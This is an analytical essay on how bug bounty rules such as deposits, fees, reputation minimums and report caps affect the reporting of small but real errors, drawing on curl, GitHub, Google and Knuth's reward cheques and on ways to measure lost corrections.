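Bounty statistics usually count a report as a success only if it identifies a vulnerability. By that measure, curl did as well in spring 2026 as in its first six years. The success rate rose from 35 percent to nearly 60 percent if other real bugs also count. According to Stenberg's weekly email of April 11, 2026, seven reports that week yielded one vulnerability, and others pointed out ordinary bugs or unclear documentation.

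These bugs are the closest thing in curl's records to small corrections, and the project had always tried to keep them. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the security team moved them to the public bug tracker after deciding that they weren't vulnerabilities. That decision could take several people hours or even days.

On October 26, 2026, curl began asking people to post suspected vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in its public tracker, keeping only high and critical ones private. More than 90 percent of submissions in recent years fell below high severity, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Volunteers can now help assess and fix minor flaws, and the team can reclassify one as an ordinary bug by changing its label. But attackers can also read about a flaw before users receive the fix.

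The team had considered ignoring low-severity vulnerabilities but couldn't because of the CVE system, which gives each publicly known vulnerability an identifier. If curl refuses an identifier for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another organisation can issue one. Each identifier creates work, because curl has to write an advisory and everyone who uses the software has to respond to it. Stenberg argues that this work protects no one when the flaw requires a combination of settings that nobody uses.

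curl therefore began raising its standard for a low-severity vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning service, OSS-Scanner, sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single batch. curl accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining finding was backwards, and the change it suggested would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings were true, but only 11 percent were vulnerabilities by curl's stricter definition.

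This change makes a label harder to get, but people can still report the bug. Reporters who want the bug fixed get the same result either way, but those who want credit for a CVE gain less and may stop reporting borderline flaws. People who disagree with a rating can publicly argue for a higher one, and Stenberg says in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) that the team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. In his weekly email of November 21, 2026, Stenberg noted a growing number of AI-assisted reports that described ordinary bugs and made no security claim.

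Curl is now limited by the time its team has to read reports and fix bugs. Eleven of the bugs in Anthropic's batch were still unfixed on November 18. Stenberg complained that AI-written reports are very long even when the problem is simple, so reading them takes a lot of time compared with the benefit of a small correction. Many also described problems that no user had ever run into. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of December 5, 2026 that Anthropic had sent 25 more findings early that month, all of low severity, and that the team had put them aside until after its next release.

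### Whom each barrier keeps out

Other bounties kept their rewards, at least for a while, and restricted who could report or what a report had to contain. When Node.js introduced its minimum Signal score, newcomers could still send a limited number of reports. Since February 2026, they have had to message a member of the security team on Slack instead. This is a much larger obstacle for someone who has noticed a single fault than for someone who expects to report flaws for years.

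The minimum can also discourage experienced researchers from reporting minor problems, because Signal is an average. Suppose, with invented scores, that a valid vulnerability earns 7 points and an ordinary bug earns none. A researcher with one vulnerability and six ordinary bugs has an average of 1.0. A seventh ordinary bug lowers it to 0.875, which is below the minimum, even though all eight reports were true and none carried a penalty.

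Node.js has since stopped paying rewards for reports too, because the Internet Bug Bounty, which had also funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new submissions. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne as saying that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them. Until then, 80 percent of the fund's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20 percent to support for fixing them. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* says the project still accepts reports and would consider resuming rewards if it found another sponsor.

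GitHub has combined several barriers. Since May 2026, it has required a working demonstration of what an attacker could achieve, and it treats a report as incomplete if it only describes the danger. It closes reports of anything on its list of ineligible findings as not applicable, which can lower the reporter's Signal. If a report reveals no significant risk but leads to a change in the code or documentation, the reporter now receives GitHub merchandise instead of money. Someone who reports a gap in the documentation can therefore receive merchandise at best, and their Signal may fall if the gap is on the list.

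In July, GitHub (2026) split the bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one that pays three to four times as much.

| Severity | Public reward | Invitation-only reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public rewards are at most half what they were before, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Suppose a researcher needs four hours to demonstrate a low-severity flaw, values that time at $200 and sees a 75 percent chance of acceptance. The report would earn $187.50 on average in the public programme, so it isn't worth making. It would earn $750 on average in the invitation-only programme.

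Researchers can qualify for the higher rewards with one critical, two high-severity, four medium-severity or seven low-severity findings. GitHub's public programme also has a minimum Signal, but newcomers can make up to four reports before it applies to them, which is enough for someone with a real finding to start building a record. Someone who finds only low-severity flaws can't reach seven in four reports, so their first few reports have to raise their Signal above the minimum.

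Newcomers can still report bugs where there is a deposit or fee, provided they can pay it. Some bounties on Cantina require a refundable deposit, such as $10 or $100, which the reporter loses if the finding is "low-effort or AI-generated". GitHub welcomes AI-assisted reports as long as the researcher has checked them. Nearly every report to curl now involves AI, so Cantina's wording could worry careful researchers who used a model to help write up a finding they wrongly believed was correct.

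Reporters make the Ethereum Foundation's small, non-refundable payment by destroying the currency, so nobody collects it. For flaws in the software that runs the network, they must also recreate the problem on a local test network or in a specified kind of test. The Foundation doesn't accept ordinary tests of one component, because they don't show how the programs react to each other. Building the demonstration may well be a greater burden on reporters than the payment. The Foundation also expects findings to be of at least low severity and generally pays nothing for purely informational ones.

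A quota has the opposite effect to a track-record rule, because it limits the people who report most. Apple's cap on open reports barely affects a user who has found one small flaw. curl now applies a similar limit to proposed code changes, allowing each contributor two open pull requests at a time.

Google's pause affects everyone who wants to report a product vulnerability through its open-source bounty, but Markovic describes other routes. Google may still accept certain flaws through its cloud bounty, and its Patch Rewards Program pays people who improve the security of its open-source projects. Someone who can write a fix may therefore still be paid for a small correction, even if they could no longer be paid for just reporting the problem. Google has promised an update on the pause in the first quarter of 2027.

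| Programme | Main barrier | Who finds it hardest to report | What a minor but real finding earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | No rewards | People who report for money | A place in the public bug tracker |
| Node.js | Minimum Signal | Newcomers | No money |
| GitHub | Working demonstration, then minimum Signal | People with little time or few past reports | $250 if it is a low-severity vulnerability, or merchandise if it only leads to a fix |
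| Cantina | Deposit on some bounties | People who can't or won't risk the money | Depends on the bounty |
| Ethereum | Non-refundable payment and a demonstration | People unsure that their finding is serious enough | Usually nothing below low severity |
| Apple | Cap on open reports | People with many findings | Depends on the finding, but it takes up one of the reporter's places |
| Google's open-source bounty | No new product vulnerabilities | Everyone | Possibly a reward for writing the fix |

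### Higher rewards at Google

In July 2024, Google tried to get better bug reports by paying more for the best ones. The largest increase took the top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, while the maximum for its least important products stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) covers the 957 vulnerabilities that 487 researchers reported to the affected programmes in 2023 and 2024. It compares the monthly numbers in the 18 months before the increase with those in the six months from July.

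| Kind of vulnerability | A month before | A month after | Rise in number | Rise in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 55% | 230% |
| Exceptionally good report | 1.5 | 4.7 | 211% | 157% |

Economists measure this kind of response as an elasticity, the percentage change in quantity divided by the percentage change in price. The elasticity was about 0.2 for all vulnerabilities together, so doubling the average reward was associated with roughly 20 percent more vulnerabilities. It was 1.3 for exceptionally good reports and 7.2 for flaws in the top tier of products, where an attack could have worldwide effects. The 95 percent confidence interval for the top-tier figure is wide, from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were few such flaws. Their number rose from about one every three months to more than three a month.

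After rewards rose at the top, the share of flaws in Google's ordinary products, the third of its main tiers, fell by about half. The share in the lowest tier, where one might have expected a decline, rose slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Wang and colleagues also sorted flaws by the seriousness of the attack instead of the importance of the product. By that measure, the share of low-severity flaws rose from about 2 to about 5 percent.

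Wang and colleagues suggest that two kinds of people report flaws to Google. Professional researchers earn much of their income from finding flaws, so they search where the pay is best. Incidental researchers come across flaws while using a product or report them as a hobby. They need enough money to justify documenting a flaw, but paying them more has little effect. This would explain why the number of new researchers stayed about the same after the increase, while a small group of newcomers found far more than earlier newcomers had. It would also explain why minor flaws kept arriving, because incidental researchers don't choose what to look for, whereas professionals who hunt for medium-value flaws can spend the same hours on a top-tier product instead.

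Suppose someone using an online document notices a minor flaw worth $500 and needs three hours to write it up. If $500 is enough for them, raising the reward to $1,000 won't affect whether they report it, but requiring a demonstration that takes two days' work might stop them. A bounty program may therefore lose more small corrections by adding barriers than by raising its top rewards, particularly if most participants are incidental researchers, as Wang and colleagues believe. However, they inferred the two groups from how much people reported, without asking about their motives.

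The study provides stronger evidence that reports changed than that the rewards caused the change. Wang and colleagues found a sudden jump in top-tier flaws in July 2024, but their estimate for all vulnerabilities was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Two Google bounties whose reward tables didn't change had no significant increase, which supports the idea that the rewards mattered. However, Google launched a separate cloud bounty in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted researchers. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value flaws remained. Google also redrew the product categories in its reward table in July, so part of the shift between tiers could come from sorting flaws differently.

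The smallest corrections aren't in the data, because Wang and colleagues counted only confirmed vulnerabilities. That excludes real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities and flaws that Google decided were too minor to track. Their data also end before AI tools became common in bug hunting, so professional and incidental researchers may behave differently now.

### True reports that count as invalid

Google may close a report as "won't fix" because the product is working as intended, because Google already knows about the problem, or because the security impact is so small that Google accepts the risk. The last two reasons apply to reports that are correct. GitHub also rejects many reports that it calls technically accurate. In a typical one, a user downloads a malicious project and runs its code, which GitHub regards as the user's own choice to trust the project.

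An operator who counts all of these as false alarms could train an AI triage system to reject small corrections. The same risk applies to the comments that developers ignore in code review.

So far, AI triage seems to make the opposite error. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 published bounty reports, 1,400 of them invalid, and tested whether language models could identify the invalid ones. GPT-5, DeepSeek and a smaller model trained for the task were accurate overall but tended to accept invalid reports. High overall accuracy is easy to achieve on this collection because accepting every report would be right 86 percent of the time. A lenient filter rejects few true corrections but leaves people to read most of the invalid reports. Published reports are also better than what bounty programs usually receive. In curl's first six years, about 65 percent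 of reports weren't even bugs.

According to Wang and colleagues, a 2023 survey by Akgul and colleagues found that rewards were among bug hunters' most important motives, and that hunters also had complaints about how bounties operate. Programmes that pay less and reject more therefore risk losing hunters by weakening that motive and adding to their complaints.

A commenter on *Death by a thousand slops* described reporting a flaw in free word-processing software: a small file could expand to an enormous size when opened and freeze the computer. By the commenter's account, the project harshly criticised them and dismissed the flaw, then quietly fixed it almost ten years later. The commenter is never sure whether a finding is good enough to report, and wrote of the project's response, "This attitude is why I don't try anymore." This is one anonymous recollection, and nobody can check how many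 later findings the commenter didn't report.

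## How high should the cost be, and how can lost corrections be counted?

An operator wants a cost that deters spammers but not careful people. If the cost is a deposit, the operator can use simple arithmetic to check whether such an amount exists.

### The range of workable deposits

Suppose every report needs a deposit *D*, which the operator keeps if it rejects the report. The deposit takes the place of the loss *L* in the reporter's decision described earlier. With *p* again the chance of acceptance, *c* the cost of preparing the report and *r* the reward, the largest deposit a reporter will risk is

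(p·r − c) / (1 − p).

A workable deposit is above this limit for spammers and below it for honest reporters.

Suppose a spammer spends $2 on each report and has a 2 percent chance of winning $1,000. The expected winnings are $20 per report, so any deposit above (20 − 2) / 0.98, or about $18, makes the spam unprofitable. Now suppose an honest person has found a minor error that earns $50 and takes $30 worth of time to write up. If the operator wrongly rejects 10 percent of good reports, this person will risk up to (45 − 30) / 0.1 = $150, so any deposit between $18 and $150 works. If the operator wrongly rejects 30 percent, the limit falls to (35 − 30) / 0.3, or about $17. No deposit works in that case, because any amount that deters the spammer also deters the honest person.

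With these amounts, the range closes once wrongful rejections reach about 29 percent. Such rejections can come from strict rules as well as careless triage. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys and received no bounty because it hadn't proved that anyone could exploit them, which it could only have done by carrying out an attack.

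A non-refundable fee has a much narrower workable range than a deposit, because the spammer loses a deposit 98 times in 100 and the honest person loses it once in ten. The spammer will pay a fee of up to $18. The honest person will pay up to $20 if the operator never rejects a good report, but only $15 if it wrongly rejects 10 percent of them. Schechter proposed that bug hunters pay the cost of processing their reports. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, objected that this would stop many of them from reporting.

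The operator can also refund the deposit when it rejects a report but believes the reporter acted in good faith. Suppose it refunds 90 percent of the honest person's rejected reports and mistakenly refunds 20 percent of the spammer's. Even if the operator wrongly rejects 30 percent of good reports, the honest person now loses the deposit on only 3 percent of good reports and will risk up to $167. The spammer will risk up to $23, so a deposit between those amounts again deters the spammer but not the honest person. In this example, such a deposit exists as long as a rejected spam report is at least 1.1 times as likely to lose its deposit as a rejected honest one.

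The next table shows the smallest reward for which someone would send a report that takes $30 worth of work. Errors with smaller rewards fall in the silent range.

| Charge for reporting | 10% of good reports rejected | 30% of good reports rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | $33 | $43 |
| $25 deposit | $36 | $54 |
| $25 deposit, with refunds for 90% of honest rejections | $34 | $44 |
| $25 fee | $61 | $79 |

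Refunds bring back nearly all the reports that the deposit deters, but they don't make up for the time the reporter spent. If the operator wrongly rejects 40 percent of good reports, a $50 error isn't worth reporting even without a deposit. Refunds also help only if people expect to get them. A newcomer who assumes that the operator will keep the money still won't risk more than $17, so an operator that gives refunds should publish how often it does so.

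Within the workable range, a low deposit is usually better, because a higher one silences more honest people without stopping more of the same spam. AI tools could raise the bottom of that range. If they cut the cost of a spam report from $2 to 10 cents, the spammer's limit rises only from $18 to $20. If they instead raise the chance of success from 2 to 5 percent, the limit rises to about $51, although the bulk reports then also contain more real findings. An operator would therefore learn more from tracking how often bulk reports are right than how much they cost to write.

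The formula also assumes that people care only about their average earnings. Near the top of the range, a cautious person may refuse to risk $140 for an average gain of $1, and some people don't have $140 to spare.

### When a barrier pays for itself

A barrier that keeps spam out can still cost the operator more than it saves. Oyama and colleagues examine this with a bug bounty model that extends earlier work by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang. In the model, expert researchers and attackers each choose how hard to search for severe bugs in a company's software. The company pays a bounty if a researcher finds a bug first and suffers the damage if an attacker does.

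Oyama and colleagues add two costs. The first is friction, the burden that anti-spam rules place on each participating researcher. Researchers join only if their expected gain covers this burden, but attackers are unaffected because they don't use the bounty platform. The second is the company's triage cost, which equals the researchers' total search effort multiplied by a triage burden β.

In the main example, an attack costs the company 30 units and there are ten attackers. Raising the friction from 0.1285 to 0.175 cuts the number of researchers from 25.8 to 8.8. The researchers who stay have fewer rivals and search about 17 percent harder, but total effort still falls by 60 percent, so attackers win more of the races.

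| Triage burden β | Company's costs before | Company's costs after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

With no triage burden, the friction leaves the company 1.18 units worse off. Each unit of triage burden increases the friction's benefit by 5.57 units, so the company breaks even at a burden of 1.18 / 5.57, or about 0.21. The friction helps the company only when the burden is higher than that.

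The figure of 0.21 isn't in dollars, so a company can't compare it with its own triage bill. But Oyama and colleagues found a break-even point in all 14 sets of assumptions they tried, and it was higher when an attack did more damage. It was 0.12 when an attack did 10 units of damage and 0.85 when it did 100, although in the second case the higher friction drove every researcher away.

A platform could easily mistake the loss for an improvement. At the higher friction, each remaining researcher's chance of being first to a given bug rises from 1.69 to 2.30 percent, so win rates and average earnings go up. These averages look better because they leave out the 17 researchers who left. But the group's combined chance of being first falls from about 44 to 20 percent.

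In practice, the remaining researchers may make up for even less of the loss than they do in the model. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne and found that each researcher can expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one bounty. The total number of bugs found rose more than proportionally with the number of researchers. This may be partly because bounties with many bugs to find probably attract more researchers.

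The company in the main example leaves its bounty unchanged when the platform changes its rules. Oyama and colleagues also consider a company that adjusts its bounty to the new friction. With a triage burden of 0.2, this company raises its bounty from 17.3 to 19.7 and keeps 42 percent of its researchers, but its costs still rise from 14.56 to 14.99. With the main example's numbers, friction never helps such a company. If it wants fewer reports, it can lower its bounty, which also saves money. This assumes that a lower bounty reduces the number of reports, and Oyama and colleagues acknowledge that the recent flood of reports followed the spread of AI tools, not a rise in bounties.

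The model contains no low-quality reports, so it omits the main benefit the rules are meant to bring. It also holds the cost of minor bugs constant, so it leaves out the loss of small corrections, although Oyama and colleagues expect friction to discourage people who look for minor bugs too.

If the unreported minor bugs cost the company another 0.5 units, it would break even at a triage burden of (1.18 + 0.5) / 5.57, or about 0.30. A company with a triage burden of 0.25 would then lose from the rule, even though the rule seems to help it when only severe bugs are counted. Counting the spam that the rule prevents would lower the break-even point again, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

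The break-even point also depends on how often attackers find bugs first. In the main example, they are first to find most of the severe bugs, which is probably unrealistic. When Oyama and colleagues assumed that attackers are first between 5 and 50 percent of the time, the break-even point fell to between 0.03 and 0.20.

### Charging for reports that nobody checked

A deposit can also change how carefully honest people work. In the model that Laszka and colleagues use, researchers divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether the flaws are real. Without a rule against invalid reports, they face no penalty for false ones, so they spend no time checking and report everything they find.

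Laszka and colleagues compare three remedies: a minimum accuracy for each researcher, a cap on the number of reports, and a deduction from the researcher's earnings for every invalid report. The deduction affects the researcher much like a lost deposit, but they call it a validation reward because the operator can offset it with higher bounties.

Suppose 80 percent of possible flaws turn out to be false, a researcher can check five in an hour, and each false report brings a $10 deduction. An hour of checking then removes four false reports on average and saves the researcher $40, so it is worthwhile only for someone whose time is worth less than that. People check the easy cases first, so each further hour saves less, and eventually they stop and send the rest unchecked.

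| Rule | Operator's gain if all researchers are alike | Operator's gain if some are worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

These gains are relative to the best result without a rule. They come from invented researchers, so the ranking of the rules matters more than the percentages. A minimum accuracy makes poor checkers meet the same standard as good ones, which takes them a lot of time. A deduction lets each person decide how much checking is worthwhile. The cap was the riskiest choice, because a badly chosen limit could leave the operator worse off than with no rule.

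When the bounty was low, none of the three rules helped, and they could discourage people from looking for flaws at all. Minor findings usually earn low bounties, so a deduction probably does the most harm to small corrections. Laszka and colleagues also count a report as invalid if the issue has no security impact or falls outside the bounty's scope, so a researcher could lose money for reporting a real but minor bug.

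They also cite HackerOne's claim that minimum accuracy scores and caps cut the share of invalid reports from 54 to about 25 percent. As with the comment filters that Kwon compares, this share alone doesn't show how many valid reports were also lost.

### What a company's own records can show

A company that also looks at the number of valid reports can sometimes tell whether a barrier has paid off. Oyama and colleagues propose a test based on the fact that attackers can't pick up more bugs than researchers have stopped reporting. The barrier has helped if

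savings > damage from one attack × drop in valid severe reports.

The savings include money not spent on triage and bounties. Suppose a new deposit saves a company $60,000 a year, while valid severe reports fall from eight to six. If an attack costs $25,000, attacks that the two missing reports would have prevented can cost at most $50,000, so the deposit has helped. If an attack costs $100,000, the damage could be anywhere from zero to $200,000, and the test is inconclusive.

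A company can detect a drop in reports much faster than a rise in successful attacks. Oyama and colleagues calculate that, for an 80 percent chance of detecting the changes in their main example, a company needs about 13 events for the drop in reports and 112 for the rise in successful attacks. They also assume that reports are about 160 times as common as attacks, so confirming the rise in attacks would take hundreds of times as long as confirming the drop in reports. Both event counts are minimums, because real records also contain delays and mistakes about what caused an attack.

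The test covers only severe bugs. To include minor ones, a company could multiply the harm done by an average minor bug by the drop in valid minor reports, and add the result. But reports might have dropped because there were fewer bugs to report, as on eBay. To find out, the company has to count bugs as well as reports.

### Planting errors of known sizes

One way to count lost corrections is to plant errors and count the ones people report. Suppose a company that publishes software manuals inserts 300 harmless errors in a month when reporting is free. The next month it inserts 300 similar ones and requires a $25 deposit. Each set has 100 small, 100 medium and 100 large errors, so the number reported of each size is also the recall for that size in percent.

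| Size of error | Recall, free reporting | Recall, $25 deposit | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 6% | 24 points |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 10 points |
| Large | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| All sizes together | 53% | 41% | 12 points |

If the company had planted only large errors, it would have concluded that the deposit was almost harmless.

The recall figures also give an estimate of how many real errors went unreported. If readers reported 12 real small errors during the month with the deposit, and real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the manuals contained about 12 / 0.06 = 200. The deposit stopped readers from reporting 24 percent of these, or 48 errors. Another 140 would have gone unreported even without it. The estimate is rough because, with only six reports out of 100, the true recall could plausibly be from 2 to 13 percent, which would put the number of real small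 errors between 95 and 540.

*To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that an AI checker of scientific papers flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers and that people confirmed 263 of them. In a separate test, the checker found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes. If it finds real mistakes at the same rate, the 60 papers contained about 438, of which it missed about 175.

Planted errors are often easier to find than real ones, which makes recall look too high and the number of lost corrections too low. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless. The researchers made harder errors by deleting text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure.

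A test also needs material without planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to every line would find every planted error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) made four copies of each of 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They left one copy unaltered and planted up to four errors in each of the others, for a total of 357. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters, and each was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a changed second decimal place, while a blatant one might be percentages that add up to more than 100.

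Most of the 12 AI reviewers found more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. The best three found between 57 and 73 percent of the subtle errors. For most reviewers, less than 10 percent of objections to the unaltered copies were clearly false. But 30 percent of objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics, and 67 percent in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that subtle mathematical errors and subtle citation errors may not be equally hard to find, so an operator should compare errors of different sizes only within one type.

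Human reviewers show lower recall in tests. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers with nine major and five minor planted errors to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. On the first paper, the reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors.

Some reviewers may notice errors that they don't report. *The Peer Review Process* describes an earlier test, from 1998, in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn planted eight errors in a paper and no reviewer found more than five. In a pair of letters by Greenhalgh and Wells, Trisha Greenhalgh describes reviewing for the BMJ in such a test. She listed three fatal flaws and judged that the paper would probably never be publishable, so a list of smaller flaws wasn't worth the time. She offered to send more comments if the editors wanted them, but they never asked.

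AI reviewers can leave out errors they have found, too. In *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewer's notes included some of the planted errors that it failed to report. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found low recall in two systems that give only the five to ten most important comments on each paper, but pointed out that recall might not capture their full value. To separate noticing from reporting, an operator could pay some people to list every error they see, however small, and compare their lists with ordinary reports.

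Planting errors is harder in a bug bounty, because researchers may suspect the company of passing off a real flaw as a planted one to avoid paying the full reward. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, suggest that the company publish a cryptographic commitment before the search begins. This works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the contents and the company can't change them later. When the search ends, the company opens it and everyone can see which bug was planted.

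Gersbach and colleagues mainly want to attract more researchers by paying a reward for the planted bug. In one of their examples, with two researchers and a small budget, this raises the company's net benefit by about a quarter. They add that the company could use planted bugs to see how many people are actively searching, and could prioritize reports from researchers who had found one.

These uses can conflict with measuring recall. A reward for planted bugs draws in people who wouldn't otherwise have searched, so recall will be higher than in an ordinary bounty. One planted bug is enough to attract researchers, but measuring recall for each size of bug takes dozens. Giving priority to people who found a planted bug would also delay the report of someone who noticed a single small fault and wasn't searching for anything else.

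### Estimating from overlap

If planting errors isn't practical, two people can check the same material separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other also finds 40, and 32 of these are the same. The second person found 32 of the first person's 40 errors, or 80 percent. If they also found 80 percent of all the errors, there are 40 / 0.8 = 50 in total. In general, the estimate is

errors found by A × errors found by B / errors found by both.

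This works only if one person finding an error doesn't make the other more likely to find it, and if all the errors are about equally easy to find. Small errors usually break the second condition. In *Discrepancy review*, pairs of reviewers compared studies with the plans researchers had registered beforehand. Their reports were similar on substantial discrepancies but less so on minor ones.

An operator should therefore make a separate estimate for each size, as in this invented example.

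| Size of error | Real number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Small | 200 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 200 |
| Both sizes pooled | 250 | 60 | 60 | 34 | 106 |

A single estimate for errors of all sizes misses more than half of them, nearly all small. But the separate estimate for small errors is sensitive to chance. If the two people had found three small errors in common instead of two, the estimate would have been 133, and with only one in common it would have been 400.

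Real data show the same pattern. For *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read 100 reports of clinical trials and looked for discrepancies. Of the discrepancies they found, 299 were found by only one scientist, 78 by two and 69 by all three. On average, each scientist found about 221 and each pair shared 95, which gives an estimated total of 221² / 95, or roughly 510. A senior scientist then noticed another 33, bringing the number found to 479.

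The true number is probably well above 510. If all the discrepancies had been equally easy to find, the three scientists would have found about 41 in common instead of 69, and far fewer would have been found by only one of them. Some were evidently easy to see and many were hard, which makes the estimate too low. Two AI checkers with the same blind spots would cause a similar problem, because the errors they found would overlap too much.

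An operator also can't use this method on reports that people had to get past a barrier to submit. If small errors aren't worth a $25 deposit, neither checker reports them, and the formula estimates only the number of errors that are worth $25 to report. Both checkers have to be able to list every error they find without such a barrier.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can instead check a random sample of items thoroughly and compare the errors with users' reports. Suppose an auditor reads 400 of a website's 10,000 pages and finds 25 small errors, only one of which a user had reported. Recall for small errors is then about 4 percent, and the whole site has roughly 24 / 400 × 10,000 = 600 unreported small errors. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be from 385 to 890.

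An audit doesn't require anyone to invent realistic errors, but it takes a lot of time. The scientists who read the clinical trial reports spent a median of 23 minutes on each, so reading 400 would take one person about 150 hours. One auditor also isn't enough, because each scientist found, on average, less than half of the 479 discrepancies. An operator could estimate how many errors an auditor misses by including a few pages with planted errors.

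Auditors need errors they can confirm. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way* simulates random audits of scientists and notes that auditors would struggle to identify false findings, because perhaps nobody has tried to repeat the study yet. It also simulates auditors who instead look for specific mistakes, such as a trial whose published outcomes differ from those in its plan. The COMPARE project had already checked 67 trials from leading medical journals for such differences and found them in 58. A wrong date or a broken command would be just as easy to confirm, but auditors could more easily disagree about whether a sentence is misleading.

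### Lowering the bar for a random group

Audits and overlap estimates show how many errors go unreported, but not how many of them people would report if reporting were easier. An operator can find out by removing the barrier for a random group of users and comparing their reports with those of other users. A wave of vandalism can distort a before-and-after comparison, such as Hill and Shaw's study of wikis, but it doesn't distort this one because it affects both groups.

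Suppose a website that requires a $25 deposit exempts 1,000 randomly chosen users for three months and compares them with another 1,000 who still have to pay.

| Reports received | With the deposit | Exempt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, large error | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Valid, small error | 12 | 60 | 48 |
| Invalid | 40 | 300 | 260 |

If triage costs $20 a report, the deposit saves the website 309 × $20 = $6,180, but the website loses 48 small corrections and perhaps one large one. If the large correction is worth $2,000, the deposit saves more than it loses only when the average small correction is worth less than about $87. If the difference of one large correction is just chance, that limit rises to about $129. The website still has to decide what a small correction is worth and compare that value with these limits.

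The comparison can overstate how many corrections the deposit loses, because once an exempt user reports an error and the website fixes it, nobody in the other group can report it. The website could avoid this by removing the deposit for randomly chosen pages rather than users. If it exempts users instead, it should choose only from accounts that existed before the trial, since spammers might open new ones in the hope of an exemption.

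The trial would still miss some lost corrections, because people who stopped visiting after the website kept their deposit won't hear that reporting is free again. The website could email a random selection of former reporters about the exemption and see how many come back.

A trial can also compare several amounts, such as no deposit, $10 and $25. In the earlier example, the spammer gave up only when the deposit exceeded $18, so a $10 deposit would have discouraged some honest people without stopping any spam.

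## Which designs let small corrections through without letting spam in?

A deposit works only if some amount deters spammers and still leaves small errors worth reporting, and sometimes no such amount exists. An operator can also change the other terms in the reporter's decision, p·v(s) − (1 − p)·L − c > 0. It can pay a small reward for even the most trivial error, have software do the reporting, count vague reports instead of judging each one, or hire people to write down everything they see.

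### The same small reward for every error

The computer scientist Donald Knuth has rewarded readers for finding errors in his books since 1968. In *Books in Print by Donald E. Knuth*, he explains that the first person to report a genuine error that isn't on his published lists, whatever its size, can claim at least $2.56 (256 cents is one dollar in base 16). Drozd (2019), in *I Got a Knuth Check for 0x$3.00*, describes earning three of these dollars for two misprints and a historical mistake.

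The gain *v(s)* is therefore the same for a missing comma as for a false theorem. Suppose writing to Knuth takes five minutes and the reader values their time at $20 an hour. The report costs them $1.67, leaving a net gain of 89 cents however trivial the error is. The spammer in the deposit example had a 2 percent chance of winning $1,000. With the same chance here, they would expect to win about 5 cents per report, less than the 10 cents that even an AI-written report cost in that example.

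Hacktoberfest also gave the same reward, a T-shirt, for changes of any size, and it attracted a flood of junk submissions. But its participants could invent changes to submit, whereas Knuth's readers can't add mistakes to a book he has already printed.

Readers seem to value the reward mostly as a trophy. In 2008, Knuth reported in *Recent News* that people had cashed only nine of the first 275 cheques he had sent since the start of 2006. That year he replaced the cheques with certificates from an imaginary bank, because criminals were using the account numbers printed on the cheques. Readers such as Drozd kept looking for errors anyway. GitHub sends a similar token, merchandise, for reports that lead to minor fixes.

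A flat reward gives readers no extra reason to work on the hard parts. Knuth wrote in the same post that hundreds of people had sent errors in his online drafts, but that he had heard nothing about several of the exercises he had worked hardest on. He suspected that readers were avoiding them, so he asked people to tell him when they had carefully read one of these exercises and its answer and believed it was completely correct. Such messages help an author tell a page that people have checked from one that nobody has read.

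Even easy errors can go unnoticed. In *Knuth reward check*, Huehn describes finding one in the first word of the first page of *Computer Modern Typefaces*, a word that almost everyone who tried the book must have read.

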